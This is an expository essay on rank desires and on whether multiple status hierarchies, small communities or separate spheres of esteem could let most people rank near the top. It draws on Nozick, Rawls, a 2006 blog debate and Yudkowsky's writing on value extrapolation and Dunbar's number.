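# Many status hierarchies as a way to satisfy everyone's desire for rank

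## What it means to want rank, and why such desires conflict

A rank desire is a desire to stand above other people by some standard, such as the desire to be the richest person in the village or the best violinist in the orchestra. Wanting to play the violin well, regardless of how well others play, is not a rank desire. Rank desires interest philosophers, economists and sociologists because these desires create conflicts between people that more wealth does not resolve. One proposed solution is that a society can maintain many standards of esteem at once, so that most people rank near the top by at least one of them.

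To see the difficulty, take Ruth and Daniel, who belong to the same chess club. Each wants to be its best player. Consider three statements:

1. Ruth is a better player than Daniel.
2. Daniel is a better player than Ruth.
3. If one player is better than another, the other is not better than the first.

Ruth gets what she wants only if 1 is true, and Daniel only if 2 is. But 3 follows from what "better" means, and 1 and 3 together rule out 2. Desires are jointly satisfiable when a single state of the world can fulfil them all. Ruth's and Daniel's desires are not jointly satisfiable, although each could be fulfilled on its own.

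A draw in every game would not help, because a tie leaves neither of them better than the other. Taking turns at the top would suit people who want to have been champion once, but Ruth and Daniel each want to be the best player now. Nor does it help to produce more of anything. If both wanted a piano and the town had only one, the town could buy a second and the conflict would be over. It cannot buy a second best player of the same club. *Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) draws a warning from this contrast, one that goes back to the economists Fred Hirsch and Robert Frank: as societies grow rich, zero-sum contests over position gain prominence, and the institutions of capitalism may handle that kind of scarcity badly. (A contest is zero-sum when others' losses always match one person's gain.)

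Many ambitions don't create this conflict. Some activities have objective standards of success, as the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) points out, and a person can measure himself against those standards instead of against other people. For example, Ruth and Daniel can both learn to solve a given chess problem in under a minute.

Whether everyone's desires can be satisfied together also matters for value extrapolation, the idea that a powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that the AI act where those wishes "cohere rather than interfere". If people would still want first place after that reflection, their wishes would interfere however accurately the AI predicted them, and it would have no agreement to act on.

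### The four parts of a rank desire

When two people each say "I want to be the best," we can't tell whether their desires conflict until we know what scale each has in mind, which people they want to be ranked among, whose judgement counts, and how high a rank would satisfy them. Changing any one of these can be enough to end the quarrel between Ruth and Daniel.

A scale is one standard that orders people, such as wealth, chess skill or piety. If Ruth wants to be the best chess player and Daniel the best pianist, their desires don't conflict. But many people want to stand well overall, which requires some way of combining scales. A person's weighting is how much he counts each scale when he judges himself or others overall. Suppose Ruth scores 9 at chess and 3 at the piano, and Daniel scores 5 at chess and 8 at the piano. Ruth counts chess three times as heavily as the piano, which gives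 her an average of 7.5 against Daniel's 5.75. Daniel counts the piano three times as heavily as chess, which gives him 7.25 against Ruth's 4.5. Ruth and Daniel each come first by their own sincere weighting. A neighbour who counted the two skills equally would put Daniel ahead, by 6.5 to 6.

Van Wietmarschen (2021), in *What is social hierarchy?*, holds that, at least across separate social settings, there is no fact about who is ahead overall apart from what Ruth, Daniel and the neighbour each think. A person may rank high in some hierarchies and low in others, but these positions don't add up to a single standing. This helps the case for satisfying rank desires by multiplying scales, because there is no overall ranking in which most of the winners would be losers. The problem can remain within a single setting, however. Van Wietmarschen discusses the anthropologist Louis Dumont's description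 of caste in India, in which Brahmins have spiritual authority and Kshatriyas have temporal power. The two scales rank the groups in opposite orders, yet Dumont judged Brahmins to be above Kshatriyas. People who live together can evidently share a view of which scales matter more, and this can place one scale's winners above another's.

A reference group is the set of people with whom someone compares himself. Observers use such groups too. According to Brennan and Pettit's *The Hidden Economy of Esteem* (2000), we always judge a person as a member of some class that the context makes salient, such as a profession, a religion, a country or the human race. The same person can therefore rank high in one group and low in another. Van Wietmarschen gives the example of an outcast at school who has high status in an online gaming community, and Melting Asphalt's *The Economics of Social Status*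 describes a worker of low standing whose church thinks highly of him. Local rank is standing within a small reference group, as opposed to standing in society or the world. If Daniel joined a weaker club across the river, he and Ruth could each be the best player in their own club. That would help only if they cared about rank within their club, not if each wanted to be the best player in the country.

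Rank can also depend on whose judgement counts. In chess, results settle most disputes, but standing in charm or piety depends on what people think. Accominotti (2024), in *Status Inequality and Status Hierarchies*, finds that sociologists have used the same word for two things. Some add up the esteem a person receives from everybody, while others look at how each observer ranks the people around him. Adding up esteem already involves a choice about how to weight it. In research on universities, for instance, a department that hires another's graduates counts as deferring to it. Researchers can count these acts of deference equally or give more weight to those from departments that themselves receive a lot of deference, and the two methods may produce different rankings.

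Observers also differ in how they rank others. Accominotti reports studies of an American survey in which respondents disagreed widely about the order of occupations by prestige, and those in lower-placed occupations disagreed the most. So two people can both be first if each cares about the opinion of a different audience, but not if each wants everyone to rank them first.

The last part of a desire for rank is its threshold. Someone may want to be first, in the top tenth, or merely not last. More people can meet a lower threshold, but as Brennan and Pettit put it, "Not everyone can be first and not everyone can be above average". The most modest threshold may matter most. Van Wietmarschen observes that even people without much ambition try not to fall, and that being treated as lower than one is hurts far more than being treated as higher. If Ruth and Daniel each want only not to be beneath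 the other, the tie that was useless before now satisfies both. It is an empirical question how many apparent desires for rank are defensive in this way, and the answer greatly affects how many people can be satisfied at once.

### Rank, esteem, prizes and envy

Rank is literally zero-sum. In a chess club of ten with no ties, the places always add up to 55, so if Ruth climbs from fifth to second, three people drop one place each. Satisfaction need not be zero-sum. If the three who dropped play for the company and do not care where they stand, they have lost nothing they wanted. The case for many status hierarchies depends heavily on this difference between rank and satisfaction.

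Esteem is another person's good opinion, and several people can have it at once. All ten members of the club can think well of one another, and if each came to think better of every other by the same amount, total esteem would rise but nobody's rank would change. Esteem and rank are easy to confuse because the word "status" covers both. In *The Significance of Status*, for example, Ridgeway and Markus (2022) define status as a form of inequality based on differences in the esteem, honour and respect that people receive, as distinct from differences in wealth or power. On that definition, equal esteem for everyone would mean no status differences, which is not what someone who wants rank is looking for.

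Brennan and Pettit argue that esteem is in limited supply, in the economist's sense that the more people seek it, the more each must do to get it. For some qualities this is a matter of logic, since we esteem the winner of an examination for scoring higher than the others, and the intelligent for being more intelligent than average. They say that even with qualities everyone could have, such as honesty and kindness, we tend to notice when someone departs from what people around them generally do, so the local average serves as the baseline. If only one householder in a town clears the rubbish from the strip outside his fence, he wins high regard. If everyone does it, he wins much less, and anyone who stops attracts disapproval.

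This argument rests on examples like these. Brennan and Pettit say that esteem depends on comparison only "in good part". The rest is esteem that people give for honesty as such, and everyone can have a share of it at the same time. They do not estimate how large this part is. If it is small, a desire for esteem will behave much like a desire for rank once everybody pursues it. If it is large, many people who seem to want to be above others could all have what they want.

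Melting Asphalt makes the stronger claim that status, though not the same thing as rank, is still roughly zero-sum because influence is limited. This is plausible for influence. A committee makes a limited number of decisions, so more sway for one member means less for another. But the argument does not apply to good opinion, which is not limited in this way.

Nobody can simply decide to think well of someone, which limits any scheme to supply more esteem. In *The Hidden Economy of Esteem*, Brennan and Pettit point out that an evaluation is an involuntary response to how its object appears. If I sell you my flattery, you will know that you have not bought my esteem. Their concern is what individuals can trade, but institutions face a similar limit. A town council can create a gardening prize, but it cannot make anyone admire the winner. *Self-esteem and social esteem*, which works with the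 same economic picture, defines the domain of esteem as whatever observers actually evaluate, so a new scale creates another first place but no esteem if nobody judges others by it.

A person may want rank for the sake of what it often brings, such as money, jobs or the best table in the restaurant. Van Wietmarschen distinguishes three reasons why people want others to value them highly: they want the advantages that follow, they want evidence of their own worth, or they want to be valued highly for its own sake. Suppose Ruth wants to be first because first place pays a thousand pounds. Another prize of the same amount would settle her dispute with Daniel. If she wants to know whether she is any good, an honest teacher might tell her. But if she wants to be above the others for its own sake, there is no substitute. Rank can also bring disadvantages, since a head of state outranks everyone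 and may be worse off for it, as a target of coups and assassins.

Critics most readily suspect envy behind the desire for rank, but envy is also a distinct motive. Aristotle defined it as pain at the good fortune of others. Many accounts, though not all, add a desire that the rival not have the good, according to the entry on envy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If Ruth envies Daniel's antique chess set in this stronger sense, a fire that destroyed it would give her what she wants. But the fire would only make them equal, so it would not satisfy a desire to rank above him. Conversely, Ruth may want to be the best player in the club and feel no pain when Daniel plays well; she may even enjoy it. Another person's loss can serve either motive. If Daniel began to play badly enough, Ruth would be ahead of him without having improved.

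### Three forms of the proposal

One old response to these conflicts was to change what people want. Luban describes a moral project that aimed to escape the zero-sum struggle for position by turning people from pride, a drive for superiority within a given hierarchy, to material self-interest. The proposal to have many hierarchies is meant to satisfy people's pride instead of replacing it. This proposal comes in three forms.

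- Many scales: a society admires many kinds of accomplishment, so that people who do badly by one standard can do well by another and give it more weight.
- Small communities: people compare themselves within groups small enough, and numerous enough, for many of them to enjoy high local rank.
- Separate spheres: each kind of good, such as money, office or honours, goes to people by its own standard, and a lead in one sphere brings no advantage in the others.

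Each form changes different parts of the desire for rank. Having many scales changes the scale and, through how people weight the scales, the judgement. Small communities change the reference group and usually the judges, since fellow members do most of the judging. Separate spheres affect the desire to stand well overall, by preventing one good, typically money, from serving as the measure of everything else. They would not change Ruth's wish to beat Daniel at chess. None of the three requires people to lower their thresholds, though all would work more easily if people did.

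All three also need people to value one another in different ways without valuing some more than others, and it is not obvious when that has happened. On van Wietmarschen's account, one social position is above another when the norms of the setting require attitudes and behaviour that amount to valuing its occupants more. Hospital staff defer to the cardiologist about hearts and to the gynaecologist about gynaecology, and this alone places neither above the other. All the norms of the setting have to be considered together, because a defender of feudalism could also say that people valued peasants as peasants and lords as lords, even though feudal norms required everyone to value lords more. Counting a town's championships therefore does not settle whether its champions are equals. One would have to see how people treat the chess champion and the darts champion when both are in the room.

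## Arguments for many scales of esteem

The philosopher Robert Nozick made an early case for many scales in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why Ruth might wish that Daniel played the piano worse, when his beautiful playing takes nothing away from her. He answered that people can only tell how well they do something by comparing themselves with others, so the best basketball player in a remote village will think less of his game once a professional arrives. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle, Goethe or Marx. Nozick replied that such a person would not think he was much good at what he did, because everyone around him would be as good. People take no pride in having an opposable thumb, and Americans no longer take pride in being able to read, though literacy has given people in other societies a sense of worth.

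Nozick was writing about self-esteem, a person's opinion of himself. Rank and the esteem of others both affect self-esteem but are distinct from it. His argument therefore shows at most how a large number of people could think well of themselves at once, which may not satisfy someone who wants others to look up to him.

### Nozick's model

Nozick offered his model as a framework for discussion and not as a contribution to psychology. It works in four steps:

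1. People hold a number of scales to be valuable. They may disagree about which scales belong on the list and about how much each one counts.
2. Each person has a factual profile, which is his actual score on every scale. On the scale of jump shots, for instance, he might make 34 baskets out of 100 from twenty feet.
3. He also has an evaluative profile, which grades each score from excellent down to awful. The grade for 34 baskets depends on how many he thinks people in his reference group can make, and on the goals he grew up with.
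4. From these grades and his weighting of the scales he forms an overall estimate of himself.

People may differ in how they get from their grades on each scale to an overall opinion of themselves. Some add up their grades, giving the important scales more weight. Some are content if they do well on one reasonably important scale, while others think badly of themselves if they fail on any. Nozick did not say how common each habit is, but the value of extra scales depends on it. Suppose Ruth, who is excellent at chess but can't sing, comes to believe that singing matters too. She loses nothing if one success is enough for her, but the new scale makes her unhappy if one failure is enough to spoil her opinion of herself. People who react in the second way would be better off with fewer scales, unless they could ignore the ones on which they do badly.

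Nozick focused mostly on people who add up their scores. Suppose that scores on each scale follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle, and that the scales vary independently. If everyone weighted the scales alike, overall scores would also follow a bell curve, and most people would have to see themselves as middling. But if people use their own weights, as Ruth and Daniel did, their opinions of themselves need not follow one. Nozick concluded that everyone might see himself as near the top. The model assumes that people know their scores fairly accurately, so this could happen without anyone misjudging his own abilities.

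Letting people choose their own weights might not put everyone first. Ruth scored 9 at chess and 3 at the piano, and Daniel scored 5 and 8. If a third player, Miriam, scores 6 and 5, neither of the others beats her at both skills, yet no weighting puts her first. She must give chess less than 40 per cent of the weight to beat Ruth, but more than 75 per cent to beat Daniel. Choosing one's own weights helps specialists more than all-rounders. Miriam needs another scale on which she does well, which is a reason to have many scales rather than two.

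Nozick also considered someone who does worse than everybody else on every scale that others think important. A kind friend might tell him that he has fulfilled more of his potential than most people. Nozick noticed that the friend had only found another scale on which this person is ahead.

A favourable weighting does little good if nobody else shares any part of it. Nozick wanted people to find scales that some others also think important, so that their good opinion of themselves would not be merely idiosyncratic. One reason comes from his own model, in which people judge a score by comparing it with other people's, so someone who is the only person pursuing a skill has nobody to compare himself with.

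Nozick allowed one exception to this account. Timothy Leary, the advocate of psychedelic drugs, once said he wanted to be the holiest, wisest and most beneficial man alive. Nozick saw nothing wrong with wanting to be as holy and wise as possible, but he found it bizarre to want to be holier than everyone else. He took this to suggest that the most important things in life do not lend themselves to comparison. If so, people who care mainly about those things do not need many scales, although he doubted there were enough such people to matter much to sociology.

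### Equalizing a scale

Nozick doubted that a government could reduce feelings of inferiority by equalizing wealth. He argued that people judge themselves by the most important scales on which they differ, so once everyone was equally wealthy, they might compare looks, intelligence, taste or athletic ability instead. That would change who felt inferior without necessarily reducing their number.

Cato Unbound's *Why Things Will Feel Worse As They Get Better* (2009) describes a similar shift among goods. People used salt and spices to set themselves apart when these were expensive, but salt is now too cheap for that. As more goods become widely available, people envy each other for the things that greater efficiency can't make more plentiful, such as Picassos or places at the ten best universities. People might therefore perceive more inequality even as material inequality falls.

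These arguments make it plausible that people find something else to compare when one difference disappears, but they don't show that the new comparison hurts as much. Having worse taste than one's neighbour may well hurt less than being poorer. Nozick suggested that "simple and natural assumptions" might even lead to a principle of the conservation of envy, but he did not say what the assumptions were.

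He also worried that levelling could make envy worse. If a society eliminated enough differences, only a few scales would be left, and many people would do badly on all of them and have no strong score to weight more heavily. In Econlib's *Envy*, the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay, who also opposed levelling, dismisses this worry as artificial. He argues that money is easy to divide and transfer, but poise, sex appeal and the ability to pass examinations are not. Even Mao's young cultural revolutionaries, he says, could not do much to reduce the range of inequalities in China.

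De Jasay has a different reason for thinking that levelling won't relieve envy. Suppose a patient in a crowded public ward resents a rich man in the hospital's penthouse suite. The patient may be pleased if the hospital moves the rich man to an ordinary private room, but might have resented him just as much if he had been in that room from the start. On this view the pleasure comes from the change and fades afterward. De Jasay compares inequality to a trigger, because a larger inequality may not cause more envy, just as a bigger trigger doesn't make a louder bang. He offers this only as a possibility, no less plausible than the usual view that smaller inequalities cause less envy, and he gives no evidence that envy works this way.

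De Jasay adds that people who like to compare themselves will keep scanning for inequalities and will always find more. This is an argument against levelling, but it is also a problem for Nozick, who hoped that people would look for scales on which they do well. De Jasay's envious people notice the scales on which somebody else does better. Additional scales give both kinds of people more to find, so the benefit of having many depends on which kind of scale people tend to look for.

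Nozick's remedy was for a society to have no common weighting of scales. People would keep different lists of scales and weight them differently, which would improve everyone's chances of finding one that suited them. He did not think a central campaign could bring this about. If a government tried to persuade everyone that money is unimportant, and almost everyone supported the effort, people would soon compare how much each had contributed to it, and those contributions would become the new common scale.

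Nozick's argument is plausible for a campaign that relies on wide agreement. It does not apply to a town council that lends rooms to any club that asks, whether for chess, choral singing or pigeon racing, because the council doesn't need anyone to agree about what matters. The argument is good against officials who try to decide which scales people should value, but much weaker against officials who make it easier for people to seek esteem on the scales they already value.

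### The dispute of 2006

Thirty-two years later, several writers argued about the same idea on their blogs. The economist David Friedman, in *The Economics of Status* (2006), recalled that as a student at Harvard he had found "Everyone at the top of his own ladder". The student actors thought everyone else was there to be their audience, and the student politicians thought their friends were there to vote for them. He also described a male nurse who ranks below the doctors at work but is a king in a medieval re-enactment society, which does not lower the doctors' status.

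A reader objected that Friedman had confused status with self-esteem, and that the actors were wrong if they thought they were important. Friedman replied that a person's status does depend on how others see him, but that he has some choice about which others matter to him. The example supports this reply, because the actors' sense of importance rested partly on a real audience that watched them for two hours in the evening.

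*Out of position* (Wilkinson, 2006) argues that there is no limit to the number of scales on which people can rank, and uses this to oppose taxes meant to discourage people from raising their relative income. The economist Richard Layard, who favored such taxes along with Robert Frank, had said that people who raise their relative income lower that of others, which harms them much as pollution does. Wilkinson, a libertarian policy analyst, agreed that only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth on any one scale, but argued that a person who is losing the contest for cars and houses can leave it and join another. New scales also appear over time, since nobody could be a chart-topping pop star before there were radios, or a champion triathlete before there were bicycles. Punk rockers compete over who is more authentic, and economics professors compete to publish in journals that few others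 read.

The political scientist Henry Farrell argued in *Class, Flatus, Parties* (2006) that the scales of esteem are themselves ranked, and that everyone involved, including those at the top of a low-ranked scale, understands this well. A world-class Scrabble player gets little respect from people who don't play competitive Scrabble, whereas a world-class footballer gets invited to parties and pursued by photographers. Farrell therefore did not believe that a despised office worker need not mind his position because he becomes a formidable elf in an online game when he gets home.

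PopMatters' *Against the case against zero-sum positionality* also objects that people cannot choose by an effort of will what brings them standing. The writer would love a thorough knowledge of Bob Dylan's albums to do so, but it means nothing to almost everyone he meets. He adds that people who take up a hobby in order to dominate it may spoil it. He plays music with two friends in a rented room every week, and he values this because nobody is ranking anybody. If people treated every pastime as a chance to come first, there would be more first places to win, but people would have fewer ways to get away from competition.

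Farrell's objection holds only if people broadly agree about which scales count for more and care about this shared ranking, not only about their standing among fellow enthusiasts. When readers pressed him, he conceded that there were gaps in the agreement and a good deal of dispute over which scale counts more. He also called many of the rankings arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason why chess should bring more prestige than Scrabble. But he still concluded that many scales can make everyone happy only if the scales are unconnected. Farrell said the elf is probably glad to be an elf, but would be much happier if he could impress people in bars with it.

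In his rejoinder, Wilkinson denied both claims. He said he was writing about status as people experience it, through the praise, deference, attention or mockery of those around them, while Farrell was talking about fame. For example, the quarterback of a champion high-school team in a football-mad Texas town never meets Peyton Manning, then one of the most famous professional quarterbacks, and so never feels inferior to him, even though Manning is better, richer and better known. This example illustrates the comfort of a small reference group well, but it gives weaker support to the argument about scales, because the boy and Manning play the same game and nobody in that town doubts that football matters.

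Wilkinson disputed the claim that people agree about the scales by asking whether Manning had higher status than John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States. He thought the question was nonsense because there is no common frame of reference for comparing quarterbacks with judges. He may be right about those two, but a ranking can leave some pairs unordered and still order others. People who can't decide between Manning and Roberts may have no trouble placing both above the best darts player in a small town. Farrell needs only clear cases like this to challenge the proposal, but he needs many of them, because most people who find a scale to excel on will find one of the humbler ones.

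Wilkinson's question about the worst player in the National Football League and the best Scrabble player in the world is harder for Farrell to answer, since people can rank pursuits without settling how many places in one are worth a place in another. If people have no settled answers to questions like this, the shared ranking is too rough for most of them to know where they stand overall.

Sanchez (2006), in *A Hierarchy of Hierarchies*, took a position between the two. He granted that a film star or the head of Microsoft will impress strangers in a bar more than an online gaming champion will, and that winning at a game won't console someone whose career and love life have failed. But he denied that subcultures form a single hierarchy. At his high school, the athletes, skaters, hippies, computer enthusiasts and drama students each probably thought they were on top. People are also good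 at attending only to their own circle, as in the story that Bobby Fischer burst in on chess players discussing politics to ask what it had to do with chess.

This evidence comes from one man's memory of one school, and a reader of Sanchez's post doubted that the skateboarders had been as confident as he described. Sanchez's example of the novelists is stronger. Danielle Steel is richer and far better known than Benjamin Kunkel, but Sanchez was sure that Kunkel considered himself higher in status, because the people whose judgement he respected thought so. Two groups of readers rank the same two writers differently on what looks like a single scale. One of Farrell's readers added that in some kinds of music, a band loses standing with its original fans when it becomes more widely successful. In such cases people knowingly reject the common ranking, and rejecting it is part of what they enjoy.

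Another of Farrell's readers suggested that people who know of a ranking but pass up easy chances to rise in it probably don't care much about it. Farrell had cited a joke chart of the science-fiction world, in which published authors look down on various kinds of fans, who look down on one another. The reader pointed out that most of those fans could easily rise. Someone who reads only novels based on television programmes, for example, could start reading Robert Heinlein tomorrow. Such fans don't bother, so they presumably care less about their place on the chart than about reading what they like. They might still want to rise, but not enough to change their reading. The argument also doesn't help people who would gladly take up a more admired pursuit but have no talent for it.

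The ranking of scales can also change. Comic book readers, for example, spent years persuading others that the graphic novel was a serious form of literature, and as more people believed them, they gained esteem for their knowledge of it. To the extent that esteem is not zero-sum, they increased the total. But if people want their pursuit to rank above others, comic books can rise only if another pursuit falls, so the competition for rank among individuals recurs among pursuits.

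The number of scales is also limited, even if the possible kinds of excellence are not. A reader who played Go, a board game with 44 amateur grades, reported that the United States had about 10,000 active players and that they still complained of being too few. When only five people came to a club meeting, the pairings could be absurd. Nozick's requirement that others value the same scale leads to this difficulty in practice, because each new scale needs people to play, judge and lose, and their time and attention are limited.

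### What the dispute implies for policy

Wilkinson thought his argument removed the case for government action against competition over status. Sanchez reached a similar conclusion for more pessimistic reasons. People who narrow their comparisons don't always choose flattering ones. A billionaire may compare himself with multi-billionaires and feel poor. If many scales offer many ways to be mediocre, levelling incomes won't help either, because people with equal incomes will compete to be the most stylish or the most learned. This is Nozick's argument about equalizing a scale. Like Nozick, Sanchez did not show that competing over other things, such as style, harms people as much as competing over money.

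Both conclusions concern only the harm that people suffer by minding their rank. The philosopher Chris Bertram, in *Relativities* (2006), listed other harms of being relatively poor. When most people own cars, shops move out of town, and those who have no car find it harder to buy what they need. Richer parents can buy their children a better education and so a better place in the queue for jobs. Bertram was somewhat sceptical that comparison itself makes people unhappy, but these other harms don't depend on it. A poor person who ranks high in another hierarchy, such as accordion playing, would still suffer them.

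In reply to Farrell, Bertram also pointed out that Fred Hirsch, who coined the term "positional goods", had in mind things like houses in places of great natural beauty. People want such houses because they are pleasant to live in, and the rich can always outbid everyone else for them. Adding new scales of esteem doesn't increase the supply of these houses.

Leaving a contest may also be harder than Wilkinson made it sound, although he admitted that switching can be extremely difficult. Cato Unbound's *one more round conspicuous consumption* (2009) grants that competitive spending is a waste of money and that anyone would be wise to avoid it, but treats policy as a separate question. It can be hard for individuals to choose well when they face a collective action problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. If everyone else applying for a job wears an expensive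 suit, an applicant who has decided that clothes don't matter may still lose the job to one of them.

### Hanson's question

In his book *Status Anxiety*, Alain de Botton took comfort in the fact that people can choose whether to seek status from industrialists, bohemians, families or philosophers. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Evasive Erudition*, asked why it is better to be in the top 4% on one of five scales than in the top 20% on a single common scale. If nobody excels on two scales, both arrangements distinguish a fifth of the population.

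Whether someone gains from having many scales depends partly on how high he wants to rank. In a town of 10,000, a person in the top 20% on a common scale may have nearly 2,000 people above him, while a person in the top 4% on a different scale has fewer than 400. Someone who wants to be among the very best will prefer the second position, provided he cares about that scale as much as he would have cared about the common one. He gains nothing if he wants only to be well above average, since the top 20% already satisfies that.

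Hanson considered the reply that people fool themselves by exaggerating the importance of whatever they are good at. He asked why this was any better than fooling oneself about one's place in the common ranking, or about how much ranking matters. This would be a serious objection if the benefit rested on self-deception, especially for anyone interested in what people would want if they knew more. But people can weight a scale heavily without believing anything false. If Ruth loves chess and is the best player in her club, she can give chess most of the weight and be right about every fact. She would be deceiving herself if she believed everyone else weighted it as she does, or if she told herself she had never cared about the piano when she had given it up because she was bad at it.

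People often come to value what they do well, and it can be hard for them to tell whether their values have really changed or they are making an excuse. One test is whether they would still give the activity the same importance after learning why they came to value it. Ruth would pass this test if she learned that she came to love chess only because she won her first games, and still loved it as much.

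Hanson explained de Botton's relief differently. He suspected that de Botton had felt anxious about ranking only moderately well on the majority's scale, then noticed that he ranked extremely well on some others and decided that his overall position was better than he had thought. Most people can't comfort themselves this way, because they aren't outstanding at anything that many others admire. Hanson's guess about de Botton's motives can't be checked, but his point about everyone else is fair, and the writers who recommend many scales tend to be doing well on one of them.

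### How much the ranking of scales matters

Suppose Farrell is right that people share a ranking of scales. How much damage this does depends on how much they care about it, and Ruth's scores can show how. By her own weighting she leads Daniel by 1.75 points. Let the shared ranking be that of the neighbour who counts chess and the piano equally, so that by this ranking she trails by half a point. If she gives the shared ranking a share *s* of her overall judgement, and her own weighting the rest, her lead is

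1.75 × (1 − *s*) − 0.5 × *s*.

This stays positive as long as *s* is below about 78 per cent, so Ruth can care a great deal about what the neighbours think and still see herself as ahead.

If the neighbours admire only the piano, she trails by 5 points in their ranking and stops seeing herself as ahead once *s* passes about 26 per cent. The result therefore depends on how lopsided the shared ranking is as well as how much people care about it. Farrell's objection takes away little of the benefit of having many scales if a society admires many things to a similar degree, but most of it if the society admires one thing above all others. Even then, people who hardly care what the society thinks keep most of the benefit.

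A common scale can also influence how people rank on other scales. Nozick observed that when people agree that some invisible quality matters most, they look for visible signs of it. Believers who cared above all about divine grace came to treat worldly success as evidence of it. If people likewise take wealth as a sign of intelligence or hard work, a rich man will get credit on several scales at once, and the scales will be less independent than they look.

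The objection is decisive for some desires, such as the wish to be ranked first by everyone. Caring less about the shared ranking also does not help when other people act on it. Friedman accepted that the police will treat a man better if they recognize his high status, whether or not he cares what they think. He also conjectured that men care about relative status partly because they compete for the same women. A man who loses that competition cannot create another potential partner as he might create another hobby. But tastes in partners differ, and a Harvard actor may well prefer to date another actor, so the shared ranking does not fully determine who succeeds in dating.

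Defenders of many scales also cannot assume that people are free to weight the scales however they please. One of Farrell's readers pointed out that Wilkinson's argument, taken to its conclusion, turns into Stoicism. If people were entirely free to decide what to care about, they could be content under any political or economic system. They would not need many scales either, because they could stop caring about rank. The proposal is useful only if people can give more weight to what they do well but still need to do well at something.

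What people can make themselves care about depends partly on who they spend time with. The office worker in Farrell's example must return each morning to colleagues who know nothing of his victories. A respected rabbi in a close Orthodox community, by contrast, meets the people who admire him every day. His neighbours bring him their disputes, and he has little need to know how outsiders rank learning in the Talmud.

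## Arguments for small communities

Rabbis in two neighbouring towns may be equally respected for the same kind of learning. Each can be the most learned person his neighbours know, because people in each town compare only those who live there.

Shrinking the reference group in this way, unlike adding scales, does not require anyone to think of a new kind of excellence or persuade others to admire it. If Daniel joins the club across the river, he and Ruth both keep playing chess, and each has fewer rivals. Farrell's objection about the ranking of scales also matters less, because the pursuit is the same. But both have to compare themselves only with members of their own club. Although Ruth can know exactly how well everyone plays the piano and still care mostly about chess, an evening spent watching grandmasters may spoil her pleasure in being first at her club.

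### Groups that do not compare themselves

The political philosopher John Rawls came to this idea by considering envy. His theory of justice permits large inequalities of wealth if they benefit the worst-off, so he had to ask whether the poor would envy the rich enough to make such a society unstable. He thought envy becomes hostile partly because people's surroundings keep reminding them how much less they have.

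Rawls (1999) argues in *A Theory of Justice* that a variety of associations makes these reminders rarer. People tend to compare themselves with members of their own group or a similar one, or with people in positions they might aspire to. A society with many associations, each with its own internal life, tends to divide into "noncomparing groups". The differences in wealth remain, but people notice them less. A plumber who spends his evenings in a brass band knows how well the other cornet players play and seldom thinks about what a surgeon across town earns.

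This spares the plumber a painful comparison without putting him above anyone, so it helps people who want to avoid feeling inferior but does little for those who want to be superior.

Members of different associations still meet in public affairs, so Rawls did not rely on separation alone. He expected that everyone would have the same basic rights in public affairs and that the better-off would not show off their wealth to demean others. He also saw that a caste system can divide people into noncomparing groups, in which they compare themselves only with others of their caste and believe that their station belongs to the natural order. Rawls rejected this solution because it depends on false beliefs. The plumber's contentment does not depend on a false belief if he knows that surgeons are rich.

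Pearson (2023), in *Warding off the Evil Eye*, calls the hope for relatively isolated associations "highly unrealistic". That would be a serious problem if the groups had to be completely separate, but Rawls claimed only that associations tend to make differences less painfully visible. A group that meets two evenings a week, such as a brass band, can do some of that.

### A world the size of a band

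Yudkowsky reached a similar idea from human evolution. *Dunbar's Function* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who compared group size in 36 primate genera with the relative size of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Relative neocortex size accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in group size. Extending this relationship to humans gave a predicted group size of 148, with a confidence interval from 100 to 230.

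Yudkowsky called a literal reading of Dunbar's number "more or less bogus". Hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30 to 50 members, and a study of guilds in an online game found that members were most closely connected in guilds of about 50. Alexander (2015), in *A Cascade Of Dunbar Numbers*, also doubts that one limit applies everywhere, because the limit should depend on whether a group lives together or meets every few weeks, and whether its members have friends elsewhere. Yudkowsky's argument depends only on the weaker claim that human minds are suited to groups far smaller than the world's population.

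He argued that people nevertheless measure themselves against the whole world. Hardly anyone meets Bill Gates or Angelina Jolie, but the media carry so many stories about people like them that such people seem to make up a large part of the population. In a world the size of a hunter-gatherer band, it would be easier to find something important to be best at, or to do something important without going unnoticed among many people with similar ideas.

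A community can be too large for every member to be the best at something worthwhile. Members could always invent more specialties, but Yudkowsky thought that being the best at "playing tennis using a football" would feel artificial. He called a specialization natural if it would arise without an oversupply of people trying to enter the field. Isaac Newton could specialize in physics, but today even the only physicist in the world would have to choose a part of it, because nobody could master the whole. If he chose a tiny part only because a thousand rivals had taken the rest, his specialization would be contrived. Yudkowsky judged that the modern world had many more than 50 natural specializations, but far fewer than one for each of its six billion people.

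His test concerns how a specialization arises, which may not settle its value to the people who take it up. The first triathlons may have looked like tennis with a football. Still, he has identified a real drawback of making room at the top by dividing pursuits ever more finely. One of his readers had seen academics specialize too narrowly to be big fish in small ponds. The same reader said that the academic stars he knew saw the world as other stars and "assorted debris". These stars also had small reference groups, but filled them with their most formidable rivals.

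Yudkowsky's more distant hope was to have one community again without making the world smaller. When there are so many specializations that nobody has heard of them all, people don't know whom to consult. But growing knowledge could open up more natural specializations, and minds might become able to keep track of many more people. If both numbers grew faster than the population, everyone could eventually belong to a single community. He was cautious about redesigning minds, however, and thought it sensible to consider changing people's surroundings too.

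A reader objected that even with better minds, most people in a vast society can't expect to be widely known or influential. Yudkowsky replied that most people could be known to most others if everyone could keep track of enough people. He also argued that one person can gain influence without others losing any, as when a good idea spreads without taking away anybody's vote on a committee. He conceded that a person's share of all influence can grow only if someone else's shrinks. His single community could therefore satisfy people who want to be known and to matter, but not everyone who wants to matter more than others do.

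### Every village on top

*Parallel Status Hierarchies* (Kaufman, 2018) describes how small groups might give people something closer to rank. A hundred villagers who agree on a ranking can't all be at the top of it. But they can agree that even the lowest villager ranks above outsiders. If every other village does the same, everyone is near the top of the hierarchy they normally have in mind. Kaufman thought birdwatchers and contra dancers, who do a kind of folk dance, rank people in much this way.

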